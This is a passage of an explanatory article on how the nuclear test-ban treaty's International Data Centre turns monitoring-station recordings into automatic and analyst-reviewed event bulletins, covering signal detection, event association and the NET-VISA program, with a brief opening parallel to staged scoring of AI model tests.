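# Automatic and analyst-reviewed event bulletins at the nuclear test-ban treaty's International Data Centre, and staged results for AI model tests

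## The test-ban treaty's data centre and the lists it issues

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. To check that states comply, it provides for a worldwide network of stations, the International Monitoring System (IMS), and an office in Vienna, the International Data Centre (IDC), which turns the stations' recordings into lists of events. Nearly all of these events are earthquakes, but a few are mine blasts and a very few have been nuclear tests. Computers at the IDC produce three lists within hours. Analysts then review the third and issue a corrected bulletin days later.

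Governments therefore get an early answer that everyone involved knows is rough, and a better one later. People who test AI models face a choice similar to one the IDC has dealt with for more than twenty years. Software can score a model's answers quickly, but human readers need much longer to check what the model actually did, and someone has to decide what to publish in the meantime.

### A ban that is not yet in force

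Article I of CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) commits each party "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The ban covers nuclear explosions of any size, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). This makes monitoring harder, because small explosions produce weak signals and small earthquakes are common.

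The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. When Tonga ratified on 7 July 2026, the totals rose to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), but nine of the 44 had still not ratified. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

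The treaty was still not in force in late 2026. In October Daryl Kimball, who directs a Washington advocacy group, said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the monitoring system was working well, though provisionally, but lacked one important tool, short-notice international inspections of the site of a suspicious event. The treaty allows these only once it is in force. Robert Floyd, the test-ban organisation's executive secretary, made the same point about inspections in a 16 November interview with Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). He was speaking about an exercise in Namibia, where some 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising an inspection of a simulated nuclear test.

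The organisation is also provisional. The treaty creates the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) only at entry into force. Until then, a Preparatory Commission of the signatory states, with a secretariat in Vienna, builds and runs the system, and most people call that body the CTBTO. The IDC's present way of working is called "provisional operation", where "provisional" refers to the centre's legal standing. Stations record data, computers process it and analysts review the results every day of the year.

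### The stations and the centre

The completed IMS will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, 337 facilities in all. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 stations as certified at the end of 2025, meaning they met the technical specifications and had become operational parts of the network. Another eight were installed but not certified. The 293 certified stations and the 14 laboratories certified to analyse radioactive particles make 307 facilities, the same number that the organisation described as certified and operating in July 2026.

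| Station type | What it records | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Average data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent when the IDC asks | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low to hear | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
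| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 of the stations, gases | 80 | 73 | 95.5% for particles, 87.3% for gases |
| All stations | | 321 | 293 | |

The last column, from the secretariat's 2025 background document, shows that certified stations do not always deliver their data. Averaged over 2024, the certified primary seismic stations supplied a little under nine-tenths of the data they should have. Stations lose power, and equipment breaks. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* also lists rodents eating the cables among the causes. The software and analysts in Vienna can use only the data that arrive.

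The data centre builds its event lists from waves recorded by seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations. Radionuclide results take longer, because wind may take days or weeks to carry radioactive material to a detector, and sampling, measuring and processing then take at least two more days. The centre also issues these results in two versions, an automatic report and a reviewed one. Only radionuclide evidence can show that an explosion was nuclear. Wave data can locate an event and suggest that it was an explosion, but large chemical explosions also produce waves.

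The IDC collects all the stations' data over a dedicated communications network, then processes, archives and distributes it. More than 30 gigabytes a day travel between the stations, the centre and the signatory states. Many states run a national data centre, usually at an earthquake institute or a radiation-monitoring agency, where their own experts can reanalyse the same data.

### One earthquake at three stations

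Suppose an earthquake strikes at noon, and three seismic stations stand 120, 180 and 240 kilometres away. The shaking spreads through the rock as several types of wave. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and move at roughly 6 kilometres a second near the surface. S waves shake the rock from side to side and move at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. The trace at the nearest station jumps 20 seconds after noon, when the P wave arrives, and again at about 34 seconds, when the S wave arrives.

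Each jump is an *arrival*: one signal at one station, with a measured time, size and, at suitably equipped stations, direction. The wave type that an analyst or a program takes it to be, P or S here, is its *phase*. The phase matters because it fixes how fast the wave should have travelled. Nobody at the station knows yet that the earthquake happened at noon or how far away it was. The recording gives only the gap between the two arrivals, and the gap is enough to work out the distance. If the distance is *d* kilometres, the S wave takes *d*/3.5 seconds and the P wave *d*/6, so

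gap = *d*/3.5 − *d*/6, and therefore *d* ≈ 8.4 × gap.

A gap of 14.3 seconds between the P and S arrivals puts the source 120 kilometres away, somewhere on a circle around the station. The other two stations give circles with radii of 180 and 240 kilometres. The three circles cross at one point, and counting back 20 seconds from the first P arrival gives an origin time of noon. An *event* is this time and place, inferred from several arrivals.

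An event in this sense is always a conclusion, because a person or program had to decide that the jumps at the three stations came from the same source. This step is called *association*. If a quarry blast near the second station went off at about the same time, and the program used that signal by mistake, the circles might not meet. Worse, they might meet in the wrong place, and the result would look valid. Mistaking an S wave for a P wave causes similar errors.

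Even with the right arrivals, the circles never cross at a single point, because the timings are slightly off and waves travel through rock at different speeds in different places. The IDC therefore gives a best estimate of the location with an *error ellipse* around it, the area on the map that should contain the event at a stated confidence. At 90% confidence, about nine in ten such ellipses should contain the true location, if the assumptions about timing errors and wave speeds are sound. The ellipse is usually long and thin when all the stations lie to one side of the event.

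*Magnitude* measures the size of an event on a logarithmic scale, where each additional whole unit means a wave ten times as large at the same distance. Waves weaken as they travel, so an analyst needs a reasonably accurate location to get a reliable magnitude.

The IMS has a harder job than this example suggests because its 50 primary seismic stations have to cover the planet. A P wave takes around ten minutes to reach a station 6,700 kilometres away. A weak event may produce only a faint P wave at a few distant stations and no readable S wave anywhere. The IDC then has to compare P arrival times across stations, so each extra arrival helps a great deal.

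### From the first automatic list to the reviewed bulletin

The IDC issues its first list of events, Standard Event List 1 (SEL1), before all the data have arrived, and then repeats the analysis twice with more data, as CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* explains. SEL1 uses the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations, which report soonest. The software uses the events in SEL1 to choose which auxiliary stations to request recordings from, and SEL2 adds those recordings. SEL2 also adds infrasound data, which arrive late because sound in air travels at about 300 metres a second and needs close to an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. SEL3 adds any other data that have arrived by then.

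All results up to this point are automatic. Analysts then review SEL3 and produce the Late Event Bulletin (LEB), from which the IDC forms the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB). The LEB contains every event in the REB, plus events that analysts consider real but that do not meet the formal evidence threshold (Kvaerna, 2011). Software then screens the REB for events that look natural.

| List | Data used | Human involvement | Delay in the shorter timetable | Delay in the 2008 timetable |
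|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEL1 | Primary seismic and hydroacoustic | None | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| SEL2 | The same, plus auxiliary seismic and infrasound | None | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| SEL3 | The same, plus late-arriving data | None | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| LEB | All available wave data | Analysts correct SEL3 and add missed events | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| REB | Events from the LEB that meet the threshold | Same review | Within 2 days | 4 to 6 days |

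The last two columns differ, though both come from the CTBTO. Its general pages on the IDC and on wave data give one, four and six hours for the automatic lists, but its *Data Processing at the International Data Centre* (April 2008) gives two, six and twelve. Figures from IDC staff also vary. A 2023 IDC poster by Qorbani gives one, four and six hours, while *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, by Graham and Le Bras, gives an hour and a half for SEL1 and four hours for SEL2.

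The sources also count the hours from different starting points. One counts from the event, another from the first recording of data, and a conference abstract, *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023), from the arrival of the waveforms in Vienna. For the primary seismic stations, these points are only minutes apart, because the waves take minutes to reach the stations and the network passes the data on within seconds. The choice of starting point therefore cannot explain the difference between six hours and twelve.

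None of these documents explains the larger gap. Perhaps the IDC has become faster since 2008, which would fit the old page's longer time for the reviewed bulletin. Or perhaps the shorter figures describe how far the processing runs behind the incoming data, and the longer ones describe when governments have the list. CTBTO's *Verification science* says SEL1 gave a good location for North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, "within two hours", which is consistent with either explanation. The timetable of one, four and six hours is the better one to use, because its sources that carry dates are fifteen years newer, but it is best treated as nominal.

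### What the treaty asks of the centre

The legal basis for this work is paragraph 18 in Part I of the treaty's Protocol. It requires the IDC to routinely apply "automatic processing methods and interactive human analysis" to the raw data and to give the resulting products to all parties free of charge. A centre that issued only automatic lists would therefore not meet the requirement, however good its software became.

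Paragraph 18 goes on to list the products:

- lists of all detected signals, and event lists and bulletins that give the uncertainty of each calculated value as well as the value itself;
- screened bulletins, which mark events consistent with natural or non-nuclear causes;
- summaries of the data, the products and the state of the system;
- extracts made to suit a particular state.

It does not set the number of event lists or when they are due. The preceding paragraph leaves procedures to an operational manual, which the first conference of the treaty's parties must approve, and that conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force. The three automatic lists and their timetable are therefore working arrangements, which the IDC's member states could change without amending the treaty.

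The same paragraph requires the centre's products to be "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and leaves those judgements to states. The IDC can report that something happened at a certain place and time, with a certain magnitude and with waves that resemble those of an explosion, but it does not declare that a country has tested a bomb. Paragraph 20 gives all states equal access to the raw and processed data so that they can judge for themselves. A government can also ask the centre for expert analysis of a particular event. The treaty treats the output as that government's own product, although every other party may see it.

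In 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a very low-yield nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's old test site. The treaty intends such accusations to come from governments. The Arms Control Association reports that monitoring data on a seismic event on the day of the alleged test are inconclusive. Without on-site inspections, there is no agreed way to look for evidence at the site.

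This division of labour probably makes early release easier to accept. Governments can use SEL1 to decide which events their own experts should examine, without anyone committing to a verdict. If analysts leave an event out of the reviewed bulletin two days later, the IDC has no accusation to withdraw.

### The experiment that came first

The system is older than the treaty. From 1976, the Group of Scientific Experts worked for twenty years, under the disarmament negotiations in Geneva, on how countries might exchange seismic data to monitor a test ban. Frode Ringdal, its scientific secretary throughout, recounts the history of the period with Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. The group's third technical test, GSETT-3, was running in 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. It had its own experimental data centre, the prototype for the one in Vienna.

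GSETT-3 already had much of the later design. It divided its stations into two tiers, with Alpha stations in the role that primary stations now have. Its data centre issued a bulletin already called the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which included only events with P waves detected at three or more primary stations.

That rule left out real events. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute that took part in GSETT-3, runs an array, a group of seismometers that together can estimate the direction a wave came from. NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (1995) compared the array's own bulletin for January to August 1995 with the GSETT-3 bulletin and found 207 events that the latter lacked. NORSAR's analysts believed that all 207 were real, although another seismic bulletin confirmed only 11. Most were too small for the GSETT-3 network to detect reliably at three stations, so the data centre had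 not made a mistake in omitting them. A bulletin that accepts events detected at only one station includes more events, but with much less information about each. NORSAR acknowledged that its own locations, based on a single array, could be wrong by several hundred kilometres.

The handover to Vienna began in 1997. The new secretariat opened in March, and in April the Preparatory Commission's technical committee set out its plans in CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997). It proposed to oversee GSETT-3 until the end of that year, with countries still taking part voluntarily, and to bring the Vienna centre into service in phases. The 1997 budget gave the IDC $4.35 million, and the plans included a communications line from Vienna to the prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia. The committee also intended to review the prototype's software and analysis procedures during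 the transfer. The archive of IDC lists that Kvaerna later used for research begins in 1999 and includes all five lists (SEL1, SEL2, SEL3, the LEB and the REB).

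## How software detects signals and groups them into events

The IDC makes all three automatic lists in the same two steps. Software first picks out the arrivals in each station's recordings separately. An association program then compares arrivals from all the stations and works out which events could have caused them.

As many as nine in ten arrivals are false, and the later steps have to deal with them. The detector lets them through because a stricter one would also miss the faint waves of small explosions. In one week of March 2009, the stations' software produced about 120,000 arrivals, from which analysts ended up with 832 events, according to *NET-VISA*, a paper by Arora, Russell and Sudderth on a newer association program.

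### From a recording to an arrival

The software processes recordings from primary seismic stations in ten-minute blocks. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a manual chapter written mostly by the organisation's own staff, describes each step. The software starts on a block when 95% of it has arrived. Before looking for seismic waves, it checks for faults such as gaps, isolated spikes, runs of zeros and repeated values. It repairs some faults by interpolation and masks the others so that later steps ignore them. If it has to mask more than about a third of a channel, it usually leaves out that channel for the whole block. An electronic spike that the software misses can look very like the sudden start of a seismic wave.

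Wind, traffic and ocean waves constantly move the ground, mostly at particular frequencies. A filter removes motion outside a chosen band, say one to two cycles a second, where the P wave of a distant event may stand out. Nobody knows beforehand which band will suit the next event, so the software filters each recording in several bands. For a typical three-component station, which records motion vertically and in two horizontal directions, it uses six bands for the vertical channel and five for the horizontal ones.

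Thirty of the 50 primary seismic stations are arrays, where the software can also use *beamforming*. If a wave crosses the ground at 10 kilometres a second and passes two sensors 2 kilometres apart, it reaches the second sensor 0.2 seconds after the first. The software can shift the second recording back by 0.2 seconds and add it to the first, which lines up the wave but not most of the noise. With nine sensors, the wave grows ninefold and unrelated noise only about threefold, so the wave stands out about three times as clearly. The right shifts depend on the wave's direction and speed, which are not yet known, so the software forms many such sums, or beams, each for a different assumed direction and speed.

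The detector itself is simple. On every beam or filtered channel, it compares the average size of the motion over about a second (the short-term average, STA) with the average over about a minute (the long-term average, LTA). If *x*(*k*) is the recorded motion at sample *k*, *S* the number of samples in the short window and *L* the effective number in the long one, then

STA(*k*) = STA(*k* − 1) + (1/*S*) × [ |*x*(*k* + *S*/2)| − |*x*(*k* − *S*/2 − 1)| ]

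LTA(*k*) = (1 − 1/*L*) × LTA(*k* − 1) + (1/*L*) × STA(*k* − *S*)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the motion counts, not its direction. The first formula adds a new sample to the short window and drops the oldest one. The second keeps nearly all of the previous long-term average and mixes in a little of an earlier short-term average. The delay of *S* samples keeps a new signal out of the background estimate for about a second. The detector declares an arrival when STA/LTA exceeds a threshold. Typical thresholds for three-component stations run from 3.5 to 6, with higher thresholds for the high-frequency bands on the vertical channel.

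For example, if a station records 40 samples a second, *S* = 40 and *L* = 2,400. The background motion averages 10 units, so the STA and LTA both start at 10. When a wave of average size 50 arrives, each new sample replaces a 10 with a 50, which raises the STA by (50 − 10)/40 = 1. After 30 samples, the STA is 40 and the ratio is 4.0. If the threshold is 4, the next sample triggers a detection, about three-quarters of a second after the wave entered the STA window. The LTA has hardly moved, and each sample of the wave that later enters it raises it by less than 0.02.

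If the motion stays at 50, though, the LTA gradually rises toward 50 too. After ten seconds it has reached about 16, and the ratio has dropped to about 3. This stops the detector from declaring one arrival after another through a windy night, but a weak wave can go undetected if it comes soon after a strong one.

A strong wave may exceed the threshold on many beams at nearly the same time, and the software keeps the beam with the highest ratio. In an example from the GERES array in Germany, three beams reached ratios of 4.4, 7.5 and 3.0 against thresholds of 3.4, 3.5 and 4.0. The first two passed, and the software kept the one at 7.5.

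The detector reacts to any sudden increase in motion, whatever the cause. It can be triggered by a passing lorry or by the *coda*, the long tail of scattered waves that follows a real arrival and has peaks of its own. Arora and colleagues found that up to half of all IMS arrivals are coda arrivals. These cause more trouble than random noise because they come from nearly the same direction and at nearly the same slant as the real wave. A program that treats them as independent arrivals may build a false second event from the tail of the first.

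Infrasound stations have their own detection software, which looks for the same pressure wave crossing several sensors. CTBTO put a new version into operation in 2025.

### Timing, direction and a first label

The trigger comes late because the wave has to fill part of the short window before the ratio is high enough. To find the true onset, the software tries splitting a few seconds of recording around the trigger at each possible moment. It models the part before the split as noise and the part after it as signal, each with its own statistics, and picks the split with the best overall fit, measured by the Akaike information criterion. It can move the onset at most two seconds from the trigger.

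Coyne and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.685 to 1.72 seconds for automatic onset times and 0.12 to 1.07 seconds for those an analyst has checked. A wave moving at 6 kilometres a second would travel about 4 to 10 kilometres in the time given for automatic onsets.

Next the software measures a wave's direction and its *slowness*, the time the wave takes to cross one kilometre (or one degree) of the Earth's surface. Waves from a distant event come up steeply and reach all the sensors of an array almost together, so their slowness is low. Waves from a nearby event travel more horizontally and have a higher slowness. Slowness therefore gives a rough distance to the source.

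At an array, the software tries many combinations of direction and slowness and keeps the one for which the shifted recordings add up to the most power. A three-component station has no spread of sensors to compare, so the software looks at how the ground moves. A P wave shakes it back and forth along the line of travel, and the orientation of that line gives the direction. How closely the motion keeps to one line is the *rectilinearity*,

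1 − (λ₂ + λ₃) / (2λ₁),

where λ₁ is the variance of the motion along its strongest axis and λ₂ and λ₃ are the variances along the two axes at right angles to it. The value is 1 for motion along a perfectly straight line and 0 for motion that is equally strong in all directions. Directions and slownesses from these stations are usually much less accurate than those from arrays.

The software can now guess at the type of wave. For arrays it goes mainly by the speed at which the wave crosses the ground, with limits that differ somewhat from station to station:

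| Speed across the array | First label |
|---|---|
| 11 km/s or more | P wave from more than about 2,200 km away |
| 5.7 to 11 km/s | P wave from a nearer event |
| 2.9 to 5.7 km/s | S wave from a nearer event |
| 2.9 km/s or less | Noise |

For three-component stations, the IDC classifies arrivals with either fixed rules or neural networks. The rules class an arrival as a P wave if its rectilinearity is above 0.7 and it has no more horizontal than vertical motion, then use its frequency to determine whether it came from near or far. The neural networks run in sequence. One separates noise from signals, another separates distant from nearby events, and the last separates nearby P waves from nearby S waves. They use the signal's period, the character of the ground motion, and the number and timing of other arrivals around it. Machine learning already had a small role in the IDC's processing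 in 2012.

These first labels are often wrong. Arora and colleagues compared them with the true phases and found that the station software labels many other kinds of wave as P. A wrong label can cause a large error in the estimated distance to the source. In the earlier example of an earthquake at noon, the S wave took about 34 seconds to reach the nearest station, 120 kilometres away. A P wave that took 34 seconds would have come from just over 200 kilometres away.

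### Searching the globe for matching arrivals

Global Association, the association program the IDC has long used, dates from the early 1990s. It divides the Earth's surface into a grid of cells. For each cell, it can calculate how long each type of wave should take to reach each station, and the direction and slowness the wave should have when it arrives.

The program takes one arrival and assumes that it is a P wave from one particular cell. Suppose three stations are 3,300, 6,700 and 10,000 kilometres from the cell, so that P waves reach them in about 6, 10 and 13 minutes. If the nearest station has an arrival at 12:06, an event in this cell must have happened at noon, and the other two stations should have arrivals at about 12:10 and 12:13. The program looks for these arrivals and checks that their direction and slowness match those expected for an event in this cell. If it finds them,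 it has a candidate event. It then repeats this for the next cell and the next starting arrival. An arrival at an auxiliary station can only be added to an existing candidate.

The program must allow a tolerance when matching arrivals, because the event may lie anywhere in the cell and real waves run a little ahead of or behind the standard travel-time tables. As a result, it produces far too many candidates. One earthquake usually gives similar candidates in several neighbouring cells, and an arrival may fit two quite different candidates.

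The program first removes near-duplicate candidates. It then assigns each disputed arrival to one candidate, based on how well the arrival fits and how good the competing candidates are in other respects. If losing an arrival leaves a candidate with too little evidence, the program drops that candidate. These steps depend on many settings that take a long time to tune. Errors are most likely when many events happen close together. The program may then split one earthquake's arrivals between two events, or combine arrivals from different earthquakes.

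Global Association's rules also prevent it from changing a phase label once an early step has fixed it. They let it use an S wave from a nearby event only if the same station also recorded the P wave, even though a station may easily miss a faint P wave and still detect the stronger S wave that follows.

### Locating an event by weighted least squares

Once the program has chosen a set of arrivals, it has to find the latitude, longitude, depth and origin time that fit them best. For each observation *i* it calculates a scaled misfit,

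*r*ᵢ = (observedᵢ − predictedᵢ) / σᵢ,  with σᵢ² = σ²(model) + σ²(measurement),

and it looks for the location and time that make the sum of all the *r*ᵢ² as small as possible. The uncertainty σᵢ combines the error of the travel-time table with the error of the measurement. Dividing by it turns seconds and degrees into plain numbers, so the program can use arrival times, directions and slownesses together.

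To see the effect of the weights, suppose that the location is known and only the origin time is missing. One arrival implies an origin time of exactly noon, with an uncertainty of 1 second. Another implies 5 seconds after noon, with an uncertainty of 2 seconds, so the first counts four times as much. The best estimate is 1 second after noon, where the sum is (1/1)² + (4/2)² = 5. Halfway between the two, at 2.5 seconds, the sum is 7.8.

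When the location is also unknown, no formula gives the answer directly, because travel time is not proportional to distance. The program starts from the trial location that Global Association supplied, calculates a small move that would reduce the sum, makes it and repeats. It stops when a move is shorter than half a kilometre and changes the origin time by less than half a second. If the moves keep growing, it stops without a solution. The final fit also provides the 90% error ellipse.

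Least squares works well when every arrival belongs to the event. An arrival that does not belong has a large influence because its misfit is squared. If it is ten σ off, it adds 100 to the sum, and the program may move the event a long way to reduce that. A misfit this large is noticeable when there are many arrivals, but with only three, the location can shift until the wrong arrival also fits, leaving little evidence of the mistake.

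Arora and colleagues examined a case of this, a magnitude 3.5 event north of New Zealand on 22 March 2009. SEL3 combined P waves at two Australian arrays with a supposed P wave at a station in Argentina. Analysts kept the two Australian arrivals but replaced the Argentine one with an S wave at a station in New Zealand. The station software had detected this S wave but not the P wave ahead of it, so Global Association's rule would have excluded it. The SEL3 location was about 8 degrees, or nearly 900 kilometres, from the analysts' location. An error ellipse does not account for this kind of mistake, because its calculation assumes that all the arrivals came from the event.

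### When unrelated arrivals line up

The same program can also assemble an event from unrelated arrivals. With 120,000 arrivals a week at some 120 seismic stations, an average station has one about every ten minutes. If the program accepts any arrival within 10 seconds of the predicted time, an unrelated one will fall into that window about 3% of the time. Over 120 stations, this rough calculation gives about four accidental matches for each trial event, on timing alone. The checks on direction and slowness remove most of them, but the program tries so many combinations of cell and starting arrival that some false events are bound to remain.

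NORSAR's *Application of detection probabilities in the IDC global phase association process* (2011) analyses one such event, which SEL3 had placed in north-west Africa based on detections at four stations. NORSAR had used years of reviewed events to estimate how large an event in a given region must be for a given station to detect it. For example, its array in northern Norway has an even chance of detecting a magnitude 3.81 event in one part of China, about 6,300 kilometres away.

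For the African event, NORSAR estimated the most likely magnitude and then each station's chance of detecting an event of that size. Three of the four stations that had supposedly detected the event had almost no chance of doing so, while a station in Niger with a 98% chance had recorded nothing. Twenty-two stations were more likely to detect the event than the third most likely of the four. Analysts had already rejected the event, and NORSAR considered it typical of many false events in SEL3.

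The lack of signals at well-placed stations revealed that the supposed earthquake was false. Global Association counts the arrivals that fit an event and makes little use of missing signals. A human seismologist would soon ask why a sensitive station close to the supposed earthquake had recorded nothing. A missing signal is evidence only if the station was working at the time, so NORSAR checked that too.

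### NET-VISA's probability model

NET-VISA, which the computer scientists Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth began to develop in 2009, builds this kind of reasoning into the search. It looks for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded and everything they failed to record. If *X* is a possible set of events and *Y* the full set of arrivals, Bayes' rule gives

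*P*(*X* | *Y*) ∝ *P*(*X*) × *P*(*Y* | *X*),

and the program tries to find the *X* for which the right-hand side is largest.

*P*(*X*) describes which events are normal for the Earth. In the original version, about 4.6 events happen each hour, and events become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. For location, the model puts 99.9% of the probability around places with past events and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over the globe, to allow for an explosion where no earthquake has ever been recorded.

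*P*(*Y* | *X*) describes the stations. For each station and each of 14 wave types, the model has a probability of detection that depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance, and a distribution for the errors in time, direction and slowness. The developers found that large errors are more common than the bell curve used in least squares predicts, so they chose a distribution with heavier tails, which reduces the effect of a single bad arrival. Other parts of the model cover the rate of false arrivals at each station, the coda, and how often the station software mislabels each wave type. NET-VISA can therefore change a label, which Global Association cannot do.

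Every candidate event gets a score. The score starts from the prior probability of such an event and multiplies it by one factor for each combination of station and wave type:

- 1 − *p* if the station has no matching arrival;
- *p* × *f* / *u* if it has one.

Here *p* is the probability that the station would detect this wave from this event, *f* is the probability of the measured time, direction and other properties if the event caused the arrival, and *u* is the probability of the same measurements if the arrival is only noise or coda. If an event's score is above 1, including the event explains the data better than leaving it out.

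A single silent station can cause the program to delete an event. In an example with invented numbers, the prior is 0.001 and three stations have good arrivals, each with *p* = 0.8 and *f*/*u* = 50. Each of these stations multiplies the score by 40, and together they raise it to 64. Five other stations recorded nothing, but each had only a 10% chance of detecting the event, so their factors of 0.9 lower the score only to 38 and the program keeps the event. If one more station with *p* = 0.98, like the one in Niger, also recorded nothing, its factor of 0.02 would lower the score to 0.76 and the program would delete the event.

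No computer can score every possible set of events, so NET-VISA improves one set step by step. It treats each arrival as a P wave from a shallow event, estimates the distance from its slowness and the bearing from its direction, and tries candidate events around that point. It reassigns each arrival to the event and wave type that give it the highest score, unless a better arrival already fills that place. It then tests 100 random changes to each event's location, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best. Finally, it deletes events with scores below 1. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a fairly good explanation and miss a better one. Simple random-sampling methods can avoid this problem, but they were slower and less accurate when the developers tried them.

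Because the location prior favors places where earthquakes are common, the program might overlook a secret nuclear test in a quiet region, although a couple of clear arrivals can outweigh an unusual location. In the New Zealand case, the location term differed by about 7 on a logarithmic scale between the SEL3 position and NET-VISA's own, while each of the two Australian P waves contributed 13 to 15. When IDC staff ran the program on data from 2013, North Korea's nuclear test of that year scored 821.5 on the same kind of scale, and the location term deducted only 12.7.

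The prior therefore doesn't decide the result for a test of that size. It could for a very small event with two or three doubtful arrivals, and a state that wanted to hide a test would presumably keep it small. The prior can also shift an event's estimated location. NET-VISA placed the New Zealand event about 2 degrees from the analysts' position, partly because past events were more common at the location it chose.

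### How NET-VISA performed against Global Association

Arora and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from two and a half months of IDC data in 2009 and tested the program on seven other days. They treated the analysts' Late Event Bulletin as correct, and counted an event as found if an automatic event lay within 5 degrees and 50 seconds of it. The IDC later ran both programs on the same arrivals in near real time for three months from June 2012. It also replayed 27.5 hours of data starting with the Tohoku earthquake off Japan in March 2011. In both tests, the IDC compared the results with the Reviewed Event Bulletin. It allowed larger differences in location and time than Arora and colleagues had, but required matching events to share at least two arrivals.

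| Test | Reviewed events | Global Association found | NET-VISA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days, March 2009 | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |
| – magnitude 3 to 4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| – magnitude above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| – detecting stations all to one side | 244 | 48.8% | 77.0% |
| Three months, from June 2012 | 7,898 | 75.0% | 86.3% |
| After the Tohoku earthquake, 2011 | 1,078 | 69.3% | 80.0% |

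In the seven-day test, NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than Global Association. The improvement was largest for events with little evidence, namely small events and those whose detecting stations were all on one side. Both programs found every event that had stations all around it. Their average location errors were nearly the same, at 97 kilometres for NET-VISA and 99 for Global Association.

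The comparison was slightly uneven. NET-VISA had a small advantage because it could start events from arrivals at auxiliary stations. But the analysts had started from Global Association's list when they made the bulletin used as the correct answer, so real events that only NET-VISA found might count as false. To check this, the developers used a US catalogue that draws on many more stations. It listed 132 events in the continental United States, of which the analysts' bulletin contained 3.0% and NET-VISA's list 14.4%. So some of NET-VISA's apparent false alarms were real earthquakes that the analysts had missed.

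The IDC's three-month trial is better evidence of what to expect in daily use. NET-VISA matched 893 more reviewed events than Global Association did. It also produced about 6,800 events with no match in the reviewed bulletin, compared with about 6,500 for Global Association. Some of the unmatched events were probably real but too weakly recorded for that bulletin. Still, in ordinary weeks NET-VISA missed fewer events but did not spare analysts many false ones.

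After the Tohoku earthquake, the difference was much larger. Only 14 of NET-VISA's 876 events had no match, compared with 461 of Global Association's 1,208. Most of these aftershocks were large enough for many stations to record, which probably helped. The IDC had to run the program on 160 processor cores to keep up, although six are normally enough.

### Which program makes the lists in 2026

The IDC was slow to make NET-VISA central to its work. Analysts have used it since January 2018 to look for events that Global Association missed, according to *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA in the IDC* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023), presented at a conference in June 2023. A talk at the same conference was titled *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023), which implies that full operational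 use was still to come.

In 2025, Working Group B, the member states' technical committee, accepted a proposal that analysts should start from NET-VISA's list of events and that authorised users in member states should also receive it. CTBTO's annual report for 2025 describes the plan as replacing the "current event formation algorithm" with NET-VISA, so Global Association was still the operational program when the committee met. It is unclear whether the replacement had happened by late 2026. The decision concerns the list analysts work from, which has been SEL3, and Global Association may continue to produce SEL1 and SEL2 for longer. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixed arrangement in September 2025, with NET-VISA events added to the Standard Event Lists.

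Earlier versions of the program regularly re-estimated their parameters from the past few months of data, and errors during this retraining could interrupt operations. The version that the committee approved takes its parameters from roughly five to ten years of data and keeps them for a year or longer. In a test on events from 13 May to 8 July, Shashkin found that this raised the overlap with the analysts' bulletin from 0.770 to 0.780. The gain is small, and the main benefit is probably that the program behaves consistently from week to week.

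The IDC may also replace the program it uses to locate events. In 2025 it began a three-phase validation of LocOO3D, which can use three-dimensional models of wave speed inside the Earth. In 2026 CTBTO asked testers from national data centres to try LocOO3D together with new software for analysts.

The 2025 annual report's account of new software mentions no machine-learning detector or phase picker, meaning a program that learns to find arrivals directly in the recordings. NET-VISA starts from the arrivals that the STA/LTA detector has declared, so it cannot recover a wave that never crossed the detector's threshold. In the three-month trial, 340 of the 7,898 reviewed events had fewer than two usable automatic arrivals, so neither program could have found them. Arora and colleagues planned a successor, SIG-VISA, that would work directly on the recordings and combine detecting signals and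 grouping them into events in one calculation.

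## What each automatic list adds, and the evidence an event needs

The IDC runs its association program three times, instead of waiting six hours and running it once, because recordings reach Vienna at very different speeds. Some are sent only when the centre requests them.

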